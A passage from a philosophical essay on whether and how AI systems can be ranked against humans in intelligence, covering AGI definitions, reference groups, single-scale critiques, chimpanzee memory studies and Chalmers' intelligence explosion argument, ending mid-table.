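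*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that the domains omit six physical or sensory abilities that are in the human model, including touch, smell and coordinated movement. An AI with full marks might be unable to make a cup of tea, which a well-educated adult can do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with taking its domains from a theory that the definition's proponents can't revise to get the verdict they favour. But they still had to choose how to weight and combine the scores, and how to adapt human tests to machines.

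The schemes therefore use different humans and report different kinds of result. The last row is Google DeepMind's bar for superintelligence, which is far above the rest.

| Scheme | Humans compared | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Skilled adults | A narrow set, or most tasks | A level |
| *A Definition of AGI* | A well-educated adult | Ten domains | Points out of 100 |
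| Burnell and colleagues | A sample of adults who finished secondary school | Ten faculties | A percentile in each |
| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Virtually all tasks of human interest | Above the bar or not |

People can easily slip from one of these groups to another. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" to mean median human performance on most cognitive tasks, and equate this with Morris and colleagues' "Competent AGI". But "Competent" refers to the median of skilled adults. On a task such as drafting a contract, the median adult and the median lawyer are very different standards.

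### Why the bar for superintelligence names a year

Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of expert-level humans. The experts coordinate well and spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and "cultural artifacts", such as textbooks, available in 2010. The machine should also be at least about ten times faster. Against a group of 20,000 experts, it would have to do better in a year or less than they could in 200,000 person-years of work.

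The group may use its best individual or a team of whatever size suits the task. This answers Bostrom's objection that the scientific community can't hold a conversation, because the group can send its best conversationalist.

The year is there because human performance depends on technology. An engineer with modern software can do things that the same engineer couldn't do in 2010, so the standard set by "humans" rises with every new tool. If people may use any technology, including the machine they are competing against, no machine could ever outperform them, because they could give it the task and do at least as well as it does. If the machine doesn't exist yet, they could in principle build it first. Genewein and colleagues judge that their group couldn't build it in ten years with the technology of 2010. That seems right, since the whole field of AI worked from 2010 to 2020 with steadily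 improving computers and was still far from superintelligence.

Fixing the year keeps the standard constant, but it gives later machines a growing advantage unrelated to intelligence. A machine built in 2035 could have access to everything people discovered after 2010. On a problem in medicine, it might beat the group mainly because it had the results of 25 more years of human research. Giving the group the same library would be fairer, but the standard would then change over time again. The description of the experts also needs to be more exact, because today's experts remember much that nobody knew in 2010.

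Genewein and colleagues consider an alternative definition that does not depend on a date. A system would be a superintelligence if it did virtually as well alone as with the help of a large group of humans. This "human obsolescence" bar could be considerably higher. A system that solves 90% of a set of problems alone might far outperform any group of people, but if it solves 95% with their help, they are not obsolete. Genewein and colleagues keep the first definition, partly because people would still have to direct even a very powerful system towards results that they find useful.

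In their view, a machine that matched human experts at everything but was no better than them would fall somewhere between AGI and superintelligence, even though no person has ever been an expert at everything.

### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. According to Erika Johnson of the same university, they define general intelligence by breadth (abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within those domains). They compare large language models (LLMs) with individual humans. Chen says that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

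The argument relies heavily on this standard to answer critics of language models. It holds that making things up doesn't rule out intelligence, because people have false memories, and that a model need not be able to do everything, because no person can. It also holds that a model doesn't need a body, because nobody doubted the intelligence of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

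The positive evidence comes in three tiers. The first is basic literacy and the ability to hold a conversation. Johnson reports that GPT-4.5 persuaded judges that it was human 73% of the time in a Turing test. The second tier includes gold-medal performance at academic olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and his co-authors hold that leading models meet the first two tiers, and that insisting on the third would be unreasonable because few humans meet it.

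The argument succeeds against anyone who expects a machine to be perfect or to know everything before calling it intelligent. But the human in the comparison changes from an olympiad medallist or a person with a doctorate when models do well to an ordinary person with a faulty memory when they fail. A machine could match a different human on each point without matching any one human on all of them. For example, an ordinary person with a faulty memory can still learn a new job over several months, but a model that retains nothing between conversations can't. Burnell and colleagues propose choosing one sample of people and comparing them with the model on everything, which would avoid this problem.

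*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus, expands on their reply in *Nature*. They argue that AGI has always meant robust and flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that benchmarks are poor evidence of this because developers can train models on similar questions. In one study they cite, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as people, but gave confident verdicts when people saw conflicting evidence and withheld judgement.

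Most of these objections don't depend on which humans AI is compared with. Ordinary adults and experts are both more flexible than a system that fails whenever a question takes an unfamiliar form. The exception is the objection based on analyses from 2023, in which AI could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in typical occupations. No individual could do most of the tasks in most occupations either, so this evidence counts more against the claim that AI matches the whole workforce than against the claim that it matches one person.

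Some of their evidence is also out of date. They wrote that models struggle with long-horizon reasoning and had solved only isolated open problems in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list later results, including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. These results don't answer the objection that people still have to choose the problems and check much of the work.

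Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind* that no reference group could settle the question. He says we already have a sufficient explanation for what language models do: engineers optimised them to predict text. We have no such explanation for human behaviour, so we attribute it to intelligence. To show that a machine was intelligent, we would need to find behaviour that its known mechanism couldn't fully explain.

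This requirement is too strict, because it would mean that people were not intelligent if neuroscientists ever explained human behaviour completely. Knowing how engineers trained a model also doesn't tell us which problems it can solve, which is what we need to measure under a behavioural standard.

The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to the question of whether machines have human-level intelligence. It describes such intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. On this view, fixing the reference group removes one source of disagreement but doesn't settle which abilities to compare. The *Nature* dispute supports this view. Even if Chen and his co-authors agreed with Marcus to compare models with a median adult, they would still disagree about whether olympiad problems or unfamiliar situations matter more.

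### Is human intelligence collective?

Chen and his co-authors chose the individual as their standard, but some researchers think this is the wrong unit. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people stand out because they learn from one another so accurately that knowledge builds up over generations. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) summarises his view as treating the collective brain, rather than the individual mind, as the unit of adaptive intelligence. A person who grew up without language, schools or other people's inventions would do badly on every test in this comparison.

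An article published by The Conversation in February 2026 argues that comparing AI with human intelligence is a category error, because human intelligence is social and embodied, and even our most advanced ideas come from shared language and institutions. It adds that machines process information in isolation and do not cooperate.

The premise that human intelligence is collective is largely right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. We can compare machines with groups, as Genewein and colleagues do. Language models also draw on the collective achievement, because they learn from text that millions of people wrote. If we let people work together, we should let machines do so too. Some AI systems already consist of several agents that divide a task, and digital copies can share what they have learned more quickly and exactly than people can.

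Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that the AI field underrates groups. Developers build single models and benchmarks rank them individually, although scientific breakthroughs usually come from communities whose members think differently. For decades, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on excess acid, and an influential study in the 1950s seemed to rule out bacteria. A few researchers kept working on the bacterial theory, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published decisive evidence for it. If all researchers had reasoned alike, they might have abandoned the correct theory.

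Their argument also suggests that a thousand copies of one model are not equivalent to a thousand researchers. Suppose each of 101 people has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 98% of the time. If 101 copies of a model with the same accuracy all make the same errors, the vote is right only 60% of the time. Real copies vary somewhat, because models choose their words partly at random, and people share errors too. Still, comparing one model with one person isn't enough to predict how large groups of each would compare.

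### Intelligence in a context

In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully. They argue that this disposition belongs to an agent together with its context, not to the agent alone. The context may include other agents, language, technology and the environment.

Barack and Jaegle use the analogy of a circuit with a battery, a wire and a socket. The whole circuit is disposed to light a bulb, but no single part or pair of parts is, since removing any one of the three leaves the bulb dark. In the same way, an accountant without records or a language model without a prompt isn't disposed to complete a tax return. They conclude that intelligence is bound to a context, particular to a task and "incommensurable among agents", which means that no single scale measures it for all agents.

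We can compare two batteries by putting each in the same circuit. If the bulb is brighter with one of them, the difference is due to the battery. Similarly, we can compare a person and a machine by giving them the same task, tools and time. This works as long as their order stays the same when the context changes, and with people and machines it often won't. Suppose a person solves 80% of a set of puzzles when they are shown as pictures and 50% when they are shown as rows of numbers, while a machine solves 40% as pictures and 90% as numbers. The person does better with pictures and the machine does better with numbers, and neither format is neutral.

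Barack and Jaegle are therefore right that a test result describes an agent in a setting. But their claim that agents are incommensurable is too general, because one agent may do better than another in every setting that anyone cares about. For example, an adult does better than a three-year-old at arithmetic whether they work on paper, aloud or with a calculator.

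## Whether one class can surpass another with no capability named

An adult does better than a three-year-old at arithmetic in any ordinary setting, but that comparison names a capability. Claims that machines will surpass humans often name none. A short argument suggests that such claims can't say much:

1. If X is more intelligent than Y, there is some difference in what they can do.
2. If the claim means that X does better at something, it is too weak, because Y usually does better at something too.
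3. If it means that X does better at everything, it is too strong, because few of the pairs that people want to compare are like that.
4. Any reading in between needs a set of tasks or a weighting, and whoever supplies one has named some capabilities after all.

### The weak, strong and intermediate readings

The first step follows from judging intelligence by behaviour. Someone who rejects that step might think that a single property makes a mind better at everything, so one mind could have more of it than another whatever tasks we chose. But psychologists disagree about whether such a property explains even the correlations among people's test scores, and nobody has shown that people and machines share one.

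On the weak reading, you and a chess engine are each more intelligent than the other. An ordering doesn't allow that, so this reading doesn't rank the two. The problem is common because when two systems are evenly matched overall, each usually leads on something.

The strong reading requires dominance, so it fails to rank some pairs that seem easy to rank. The technology writer Kevin Kelly points out in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017) that a squirrel can remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years. If no person can do that, people aren't more intelligent than squirrels on the strong reading.

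Saying "X does better at most things" still involves weights, because we can't count tasks without deciding where one ends and the next begins. Suppose we compare a person with a pocket calculator on arithmetic, conversation and cooking. The person wins two out of three. If we split arithmetic into addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, the calculator wins four out of six.

The fourth step has a gap, though. Someone can claim that X ranks higher under every reasonable weighting without choosing one. We do this with other words that combine several measures. A palace is bigger than a cottage whether "bigger" refers to floor area, volume or the number of rooms, so nobody has to say which they mean. The claim about X still depends on facts about capabilities, and it would be wrong if a reasonable weighting reversed the order. The speaker needs good reason to think that the choice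 of capabilities won't change the order, but doesn't have to list them.

Comparing classes also requires choosing what to compare, such as their averages or their best members. "Men are taller than women" is true of the averages, although many women are taller than many men. People who say that machines will surpass humans can't mean the average machine, since most computers are in things like phones and washing machines. They usually mean the best machines, but they may be comparing them with the average person or with the best one.

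### The case against a single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against the "linear model", which holds that we can rank all intelligent beings, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. They note that people who predict exponential growth in intelligence often rely on this model, because a graph of that growth needs a quantity on its vertical axis.

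The two philosophers define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. A system may do well with some goals and environments and badly with others, and the philosophers see no way to sort and weight the great many possible ones that isn't arbitrary. If one model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another model that is about as plausible will give a very different result.

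Using humans as the standard doesn't solve this problem, in their view. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, although they can't spell, so it's unclear why humans rather than apes should be the standard. People also depend on a narrow range of conditions. A language model on a server in the desert with no power achieves nothing, but neither does a person in the deep sea. By a dolphin's standard, people would also fall short, because they can't communicate by echolocation.

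They also doubt that "general intelligence" refers to one real thing. Recognising objects in a cluttered room, grasping with five fingers and understanding speech all require intelligence. Leaving these abilities out ignores much of what people's minds do and what AI researchers have worked on, but combining them with verbal puzzles gives just one of many possible composites.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because its strengths and weaknesses don't follow the human pattern. An image classifier may recognise thousands of kinds of objects, then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle after a change to the picture that people can't see. If intelligence is measured on a single scale, such an error suggests that the system is far below us. They reply that optical illusions fool people just as badly, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. This is a good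 reply to anyone who relies on one error, but it is weaker against someone who has found hundreds of errors in different kinds of work, because those are evidence about the system's capabilities.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument against a single number is convincing, but it doesn't exclude every comparison. A plausible Model Y is guaranteed only when each side leads on something that matters. If one system leads on every task, no set of positive weights can reverse the order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a similar comparison themselves when they say that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". If different metrics can give the same ordering for narrowness, they can sometimes do so for intelligence too.

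The computer scientist Ernest Davis made an earlier version of the case in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book. He objects that Bostrom treats intelligence as a quantity with a single value that can grow almost without limit. Davis accepts that some quantities connected with intelligence do have a single value, such as processing speed, brain size and memory size. But we don't know how they relate to intelligence, and they don't seem to explain much of the difference between people.

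Davis gives an example of how picturing intelligence as a single line can mislead. Bostrom, following Yudkowsky, notes that the difference between Einstein and a village idiot is tiny compared with the difference between a person and a mouse. Davis agrees, but denies that AI must therefore get from the average person to Einstein much faster than from mouse to person. We know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the abilities everyone shares, so getting from the average person to Einstein could take longer, even though the difference is smaller.

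*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, quotes Bostrom as saying that the single dimension is inessential and that one could instead represent a system's abilities as a profile in many dimensions. Bostrom is also sceptical about single scores for machines. If we learned that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, he writes, we would have no idea what it could do. It might only have special-purpose programs for solving IQ questions. Davis and Bostrom agree that intelligence isn't really one number, but they disagree about how much of Bostrom's argument holds without that simplification.

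Kelly goes further than Davis and calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He thinks people imagine intelligence as something like loudness, which can always go up, or as a ladder with animals on the lower rungs. If there were such a ladder, we should be able to rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot, a horse and a blue whale, but he says we have no scientific evidence for such a ranking. He expects AI to produce many new kinds of mind that differ from the human mind without being above it.

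He also argues that no single machine will do everything better than we do, because engineers always face trade-offs and a general-purpose tool can't outperform specialised ones. After 200 years of industry, machines as a class can run faster, lift more and cut more precisely than people, but no one machine beats an average person at every physical task. The trade-off applies among systems with the same resources, but a general machine could use far more energy and hardware than a brain does, and it would only have to outperform us, not the specialised machines. A large all-purpose computer can be worse at chess than a dedicated chess machine of the same size and still beat every person.

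An essay published in 2026 by the newsletter Notes from the Circus objects to treating intelligence as a quantity. It draws on the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that an attribute is quantitative only if its amounts are made up of smaller amounts, as a two-metre plank is made up of two one-metre lengths. Scientists have to establish this separately from building a test that produces numbers, and in Michell's view psychologists skipped that step. But an attribute can have an order without being quantitative. Even if intelligence doesn't come in amounts, one mind could still be more intelligent than another, just as minerals can be ranked by which ones scratch which.

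### Better on every dimension

Kelly argues that because intelligence has many dimensions, "smarter than humans" is meaningless. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives a counterexample from baseball. A centre fielder has to run, throw, judge pitches, and hit with accuracy and power. Although the job has several dimensions, every major-league centre fielder is far better at it than the post's author, because they beat him at every component skill.

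This is enough to refute Kelly's inference. A system that surpassed us on every dimension of intelligence would be smarter than us, however many dimensions there were. But a commenter on the post pointed out that we know what skills a centre fielder needs and can measure them fairly objectively, whereas we have no such list for intelligence. The example therefore shows that "smarter than humans" can have a clear meaning, but it doesn't show that we could tell when a machine had met the condition.

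The author also accepts that each side currently leads on some dimensions and may do so for a long time. If intelligence stays multidimensional, the author expects machines to overtake us on one dimension after another, with no single moment at which they surpass us overall. On the strong reading, the order stays undecided until machines lead on every dimension, although most people would probably have stopped arguing about it long before then.

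### The chimpanzee reply

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree with the critics that intelligence isn't a scalar, a quantity that one number can express. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reply that animal intelligence isn't a scalar either, and yet "humans are able to blow chimpanzees out of the water". They think a similar gap could open between machines and us, however complicated intelligence is.

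For a time, chimpanzees seemed to surpass humans in at least one respect. Inoue and Matsuzawa, in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), taught six chimpanzees at Kyoto University to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. To test memory, they then showed five numerals, such as 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, in random places for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds before covering them with white squares. The participant had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they covered. A random guess had a 1 in 120 chance of being right. The shortest display was too brief for the eyes to move around the screen.

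Ayumu, a young male, performed best. He got about 79% of trials right when the display lasted 210 milliseconds, about as well as when he had longer to look. Nine university students got worse as the display got shorter, and Ayumu was clearly ahead of them at 430 and 210 milliseconds. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than human adults.

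But unlike the students, Ayumu had practised. He also had ten sessions of 50 trials in the final test, while each student had one. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, found that two people matched Ayumu's accuracy after practising. The blogger Jason Collins, who had reported the original result in 2012 as a win for chimpanzees, corrects this in *Humans 1, Chimps 0* and adds that Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson trained two university students to do better than Ayumu.

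Those results concern five numerals, and chimpanzees may still be ahead on longer lists. Roberts and Quillinan, in *The Chimp Challenge*, put the task online, and about 170 people played. On five numerals, 66 players came within 5% of Ayumu's score, but Roberts and Quillinan had selected players who did well, and the task was easier because the numerals always ran in sequence from 1. With nine numerals, players succeeded in 75 of 2,347 attempts, and the best player got 18% right. Chimpanzees reportedly get 80% right with eight numerals. Practice could again explain much of the difference, since half of the online players did 24 trials or fewer.

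It also isn't clear what Ayumu's task measures. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, reviewed a wide range of experiments and concluded that chimpanzees can hold about two items in working memory, roughly the same as a four- or five-year-old child, compared with about seven for human adults. According to Collins, they also question whether the task tests working memory at all. So a chimpanzee could beat us at remembering where numerals flashed up and still have a much worse working memory.

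If chimpanzees really are better at remembering eight numerals, then humans don't dominate them, and on the strong reading humans aren't more intelligent. Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion, so the strong reading isn't what people mean. They don't seem to have a particular weighting in mind either. They are confident that humans are more intelligent because chimpanzees lead on so few tasks. If humans led by 60 points on 99 tasks and chimpanzees led by 60 points on one, chimpanzees would come first only if that one task had more than half of the total weight, and no sensible account of intelligence gives that much weight to remembering numerals.

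Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that one species can clearly surpass another even if no one measures intelligence with a single number or lists the capabilities involved. Their reply works because almost every reasonable list would rank humans above chimpanzees. That agreement doesn't extend to every pair of minds. A machine that could write software but couldn't learn a new job over several months would lead humans on many tasks that matter and trail them on others, so reasonable people could rank it either way. Their reply does show that the lack of a single scale wouldn't prevent machines from surpassing humans as clearly as humans surpass chimpanzees.

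### The chess reply

Another reply, which Yudkowsky has often used, is that we can expect a much more intelligent machine to beat us without knowing how it will do so. A beginner at chess can likewise be almost certain of losing to a grandmaster without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves. A beginner who could always predict them could play equally well.

This is a good answer to critics who refuse to worry about a machine until someone describes exactly how it would defeat us. But it doesn't show that a comparison needs no capability, because winning at chess is itself a well-defined capability. The beginner doesn't know the moves, but knows what counts as winning and has strong evidence about who will win. Chess ratings are based on real games, and a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%.

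The prediction also covers only chess. The same grandmaster might lose to the beginner at poker, or fail to persuade him to lend money. To apply the chess reply to conflicts between machines and humanity, we would have to name the corresponding capability, perhaps getting one's way against determined human opposition, and we would need evidence that the machine had it. There are no ratings for such contests, so the evidence would have to come from the machine's performance at tasks like planning, persuasion and breaking into computers.

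### Ordering by who wins

Minds could be ordered by open competition. X ranks above Y if X usually gets its way when the two want incompatible things and may use any means. Nobody would have to weight persuasion against mathematics, because the contest would determine how much each mattered. MIRI uses "intelligence" in a similar way, to mean the kind of power that doesn't depend on an agent's physical strength or the particular features of its environment.

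That qualification is necessary because contests depend on much besides intelligence. A lion beats an unarmed mathematician, and a poor chess player can beat a better one who starts without a queen. Davis warns against assuming that a large gain in intelligence brings an equally large gain in power. Bostrom expects a supercomputer to compare to us as a person does to a mouse, and Davis asks what would follow if the comparison were more like an elephant and a mouse. An elephant's brain is vastly larger than a mouse's, but elephants don't control what mice do. We would therefore have to give both sides equal starting positions to order minds by competition. But people now own the power stations and factories, so the result would be little evidence of who would win a real contest.

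The results may also form a cycle. In many strategy games, an early attack defeats an opponent who is slowly building up an economy, the slow build-up overtakes an opponent who spends everything on defence, and the strong defence survives the early attack. Suppose that systems A, B and C each use only one of these plans, in that order, and that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A in 80% of their games. No set of ratings can represent these results. The best-fitting ratings are equal, which would make every game an even match.

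Cycles should be less common among systems that can change plans. A system that used all three plans well and could recognise which one its opponent had chosen would beat A, B and C. So an ordering by competition may work quite well at the top, where players are flexible, or when one side is far ahead. It works less well among specialists. Contests with more than two sides complicate it further, because two weaker players can unite against a stronger one.

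### Ordering by inclusion

One way to rank systems without a list of tasks is to check whether one can run another as a part of itself, at no loss. If X can run Y this way, X can pass any task to Y and return Y's result. X is therefore at least as capable as Y on every task, including tasks nobody has thought of. The ordering is also transitive, because if X contains Y and Y contains Z, then X contains Z.

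A person with a calculator contains a person without one in this sense, and an AI system that can call on an older model as a tool contains that model. Capability is about what a system can do, so this holds even if the person with the calculator sometimes trusts their own mental arithmetic and gets it wrong, because they could have used the calculator.

Inclusion shows only that X is at least as capable as Y. If each can run the other without loss, they are equally capable. To show that X is strictly more capable, we need at least one task that X does better. "Behaving exactly like X" can't be that task, because every system is best at being itself, so counting it would only bring back the weak reading.

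The condition "at no loss" is also hard to meet. If X takes half a second to decide that Y should handle a task, X will do worse than Y wherever half a second matters, as on Ayumu's test. Running Y uses memory that X may need for something else. Y must receive everything it would have received on its own. A computer running a perfect emulation of a surgeon's brain would be less capable than the surgeon if it had no hands.

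Today's AI systems don't contain people, so inclusion doesn't rank them above us. A computer that could run faithful emulations of the best experts in every field would be at least as capable as each of those experts on any task that didn't need a body. This would be possible only if a computer could reproduce everything a brain does. Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2020), in *Are people smarter than machines?*, suggest that it may not be able to. Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. They think that people can appreciate this limit but no machine could. I find this unpersuasive, because computers can check formal proofs of Turing's result, and it is unclear what further ability "appreciating" it would give us.

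People can try to include machines as well. A person who may use an AI system is at least as capable as the system on any task they can pass to it quickly enough. This is why Genewein and colleagues had to limit their human experts to the technology of 2010. Inclusion therefore favours whichever side can use the other, and people's capabilities wouldn't include those of a machine that refused to help them or that they couldn't afford.

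### The argument from universality

The physicist David Deutsch argues that humans are universal explainers, meaning that we can understand anything that anyone can explain. On this view, an AI might think faster or remember more, but it couldn't have ideas that were forever beyond us. It also implies that a single threshold separates us from chimpanzees, which aren't universal explainers, and that no similar threshold lies above us.

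Part of the argument comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 Turing described the universal machine, which can run any program, and he later wrote that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, under strict discipline, "is in effect a universal machine". Every AI system is a program, so a person could carry out its steps by hand and eventually produce the same output.

The problem is that this would take too long. A language model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers that developers adjust in training, does roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications for each word or part of a word. A person doing one per second, without sleeping, would need more than 6,000 years to finish the first word. If all 8 billion people shared the work perfectly, it would take 25 seconds. No real person could also do 200 billion calculations without making a mistake.

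Kelly points out that all universal computers are equivalent only if they have unlimited time and memory, which no real system has. Calling them equivalent "in principle" ignores both limits, and with them nearly every difference we care about. Given enough time, a 1980s home computer with unlimited storage could run any modern AI system. By this standard it is as capable as the largest data centre, and a dull student is as capable as Einstein. We therefore can't learn much from this standard about whether machines will surpass people.

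Someone who carries out a program by hand also needs to have the program already. If a machine discovers a new drug, a person could in principle have taken the same steps, but only after someone had written them down. Following the steps would not make the person understand the drug, because they would only be doing the arithmetic that the machine's circuits do.

Deutsch's claim about explanation is stronger than Turing's claim about computation, and less certain. If people can eventually follow any explanation, we could understand a superintelligence's discoveries once it explained them, even if we could never have made them. This would matter a great deal to anyone checking its work. But people's ability to follow a program's steps doesn't establish Deutsch's claim, and no example could prove it, because every idea we have understood so far was within our reach.

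Maguire and colleagues start from the same theory of computation and conclude that the question of whether machines can match people in general isn't well defined. One of their arguments is that no finite test can prove that a system always gets a task right, because another system could give the same right answers and still be wrong on a question that the examiner didn't ask. They recommend asking how useful machines are at particular tasks instead. The recommendation is sensible, but the argument applies equally to calculators, which we have good reason to trust without having checked every sum.

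### Speed against quality

Bostrom divides superintelligence into speed, collective and quality forms. Deutsch's argument allows only the first, plus greater memory. Davis thinks greater speed matters little because it only saves time. If machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, he writes, A can do anything B can if you wait ten times as long.

MIRI replies that saving time is what matters. Bostrom estimates that it is physically possible to think at least a million times as fast as a human brain. An artificial scientist at that speed could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. A person who went back a thousand years with today's knowledge and technology might become very powerful, and MIRI suggests that fast machines could gain a similar advantage over us.

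The size of the advantage depends on how much of the work is thinking. Suppose a research project requires ten years of thought followed by ten years of waiting for experiments. Thinking a million times as fast reduces the first part to about five minutes, but the project still takes ten years, which is only twice as fast. MIRI acknowledges this problem and gives the example of a discovery that requires someone to build a particle accelerator first. Kelly thinks this is the usual situation in science, and that nobody could work out how human cells age just by reading the existing literature and thinking. A fast thinker might need fewer experiments, because it could choose them better, but it would still have to wait for the results.

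When tasks have deadlines, a difference in speed is a difference in capability. Suppose we run two copies of a program, one a thousand times as fast as the other. The fast copy can do whatever the slow one does by any deadline, since it can finish early and wait. It also succeeds at some tasks on which the slow copy runs out of time. We can therefore rank the fast copy above the slow one by inclusion, without choosing any tasks or weights. Someone who treats speed and intelligence as separate, as Chalmers does, may prefer to call the fast copy more capable rather than more intelligent, but the choice of word makes no difference to anyone competing against it.

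Memory can make a similar difference. Read and colleagues argue that a larger working memory made our complex technology and social life possible. If they are right, much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from being able to hold about seven things in mind instead of two, so a gap need not be small just because it comes only from more memory. Deutsch can answer that paper removes the limit on what people can store, but finding and reading what is on the paper takes time.

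Without limits on time, even a difference in the quality of thinking becomes a difference in speed. A person with no talent for mathematics could find any proof by writing down every possible sequence of letters and checking each one. With a 26-letter alphabet, there are about 3 × 10^141 sequences of just 100 letters. A good mathematician finds a proof after looking at a tiny fraction of these. By Davis's standard, the mathematician has only saved time, but people would normally call the ability to do this mathematical talent.

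A collective superintelligence fits the same pattern. One person could in principle do the work of a thousand engineers on an airliner, one job after another, but would die before finishing it. It therefore matters less than it seems whether a machine's advantage over us comes from speed, numbers or quality. If a machine reliably solves problems within a year that people couldn't solve in a century, it surpasses us at solving those problems, whichever of these explains it.

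### "Whatever surpasses us"

Some people avoid the problem by defining the machines as a class that surpasses us. If "superintelligence" means any system far more intelligent than humans, then superintelligences are more intelligent than humans by definition, just as giants are taller than other people. The statement is true whether or not any such system exists, so it can't be evidence that one is coming.

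The label has some content, because anyone who applies it to a machine claims that the machine meets the definition. Under a definition like Bostrom's, that claim covers virtually every domain of interest. A definition that only mentions "intelligence" doesn't specify the class until the speaker can say what would count as a failure, such as whether a system that wrote excellent software but couldn't learn a new job would still belong.

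The members of such a class also need not resemble one another, and we may not be able to rank them. Suppose two machines both outperform every person in mathematics and in persuasion. If the first is better at mathematics and the second is more persuasive, neither ranks above the other on both tasks. "Beyond human level" can thus describe systems that differ in many ways, even when everyone agrees which systems it includes. Kelly's list of imaginable minds includes a fast mind like ours, a slow one with a vast memory, and a hive of many smart minds that doesn't know it is a hive.

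People who use the label often draw a comparison with animals. Bostrom said in a 2015 radio interview that machines more intelligent than humans could be very powerful relative to us, and gave the example of gorillas, whose fate depends on what people do. A second 2026 essay in Notes from the Circus criticizes such comparisons for combining several separate claims in one adjective, so that being better at a task is treated as being generally smarter, and being generally smarter as being able to overpower anyone who objects.

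The complaint is a fair criticism of the shortcut, although Bostrom's book discusses particular abilities, such as strategy, hacking and social manipulation. Gorillas depend on us because people can cut down forests, make guns and pass laws to protect wildlife, and gorillas can't stop us. To put humans in the gorilla's position, a machine would need abilities that gave it similar control over things we depend on. We can't tell from the phrase "more intelligent than us" which abilities those are, or whether the machine has them.

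## What forecasts and the intelligence explosion argument need from the ordering

Comparing ourselves with gorillas assumes that machines will one day be far more intelligent than us. People usually expect this because of the intelligence explosion that Good described in 1965. Chalmers turned Good's passage into a formal argument, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise they reject. The argument uses his three levels: AI (as intelligent as an average person), AI+ (more intelligent than any person) and AI++ (as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse).

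1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a lack of resources or a decision not to build them.

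### Which steps need more than an order

The first two premises need only an ordering of systems by intelligence. Chalmers supports the second by arguing that researchers will probably produce AI by a method they can easily improve, such as a learning algorithm. Brain emulation isn't such a method, because making an emulation more faithful doesn't make it more intelligent, but he expects that emulations would help researchers find one.

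The third premise needs more from the ordering. Suppose the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some amount, δ. Chalmers argues that it can create a system more intelligent than itself by at least δ, that this system can do the same, and that enough such steps lead to AI++.

If we knew only that every system creates a better one, we couldn't conclude that any of them reaches AI++. Suppose the first successor is 10% more intelligent than its creator, the next is 5% more intelligent than the first, the next 2.5%, and so on. Each outranks the one before, but none is more than about 21% more intelligent than the original system. To exclude this, Chalmers relies on a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Whether increases are proportionate depends on ratios, so the thesis needs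 a scale with a true zero.

He concedes that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. Suppose a person scores 100 and each generation of machines doubles the score of the last.

| Generation | Score | Gain | Logarithm of score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a person) | 100 | | 2.00 | |
| 1 | 200 | 100% | 2.30 | 15% |
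| 2 | 400 | 100% | 2.60 | 13% |
| 3 | 800 | 100% | 2.90 | 12% |
| 7 | 12,800 | 100% | 4.11 | 8% |

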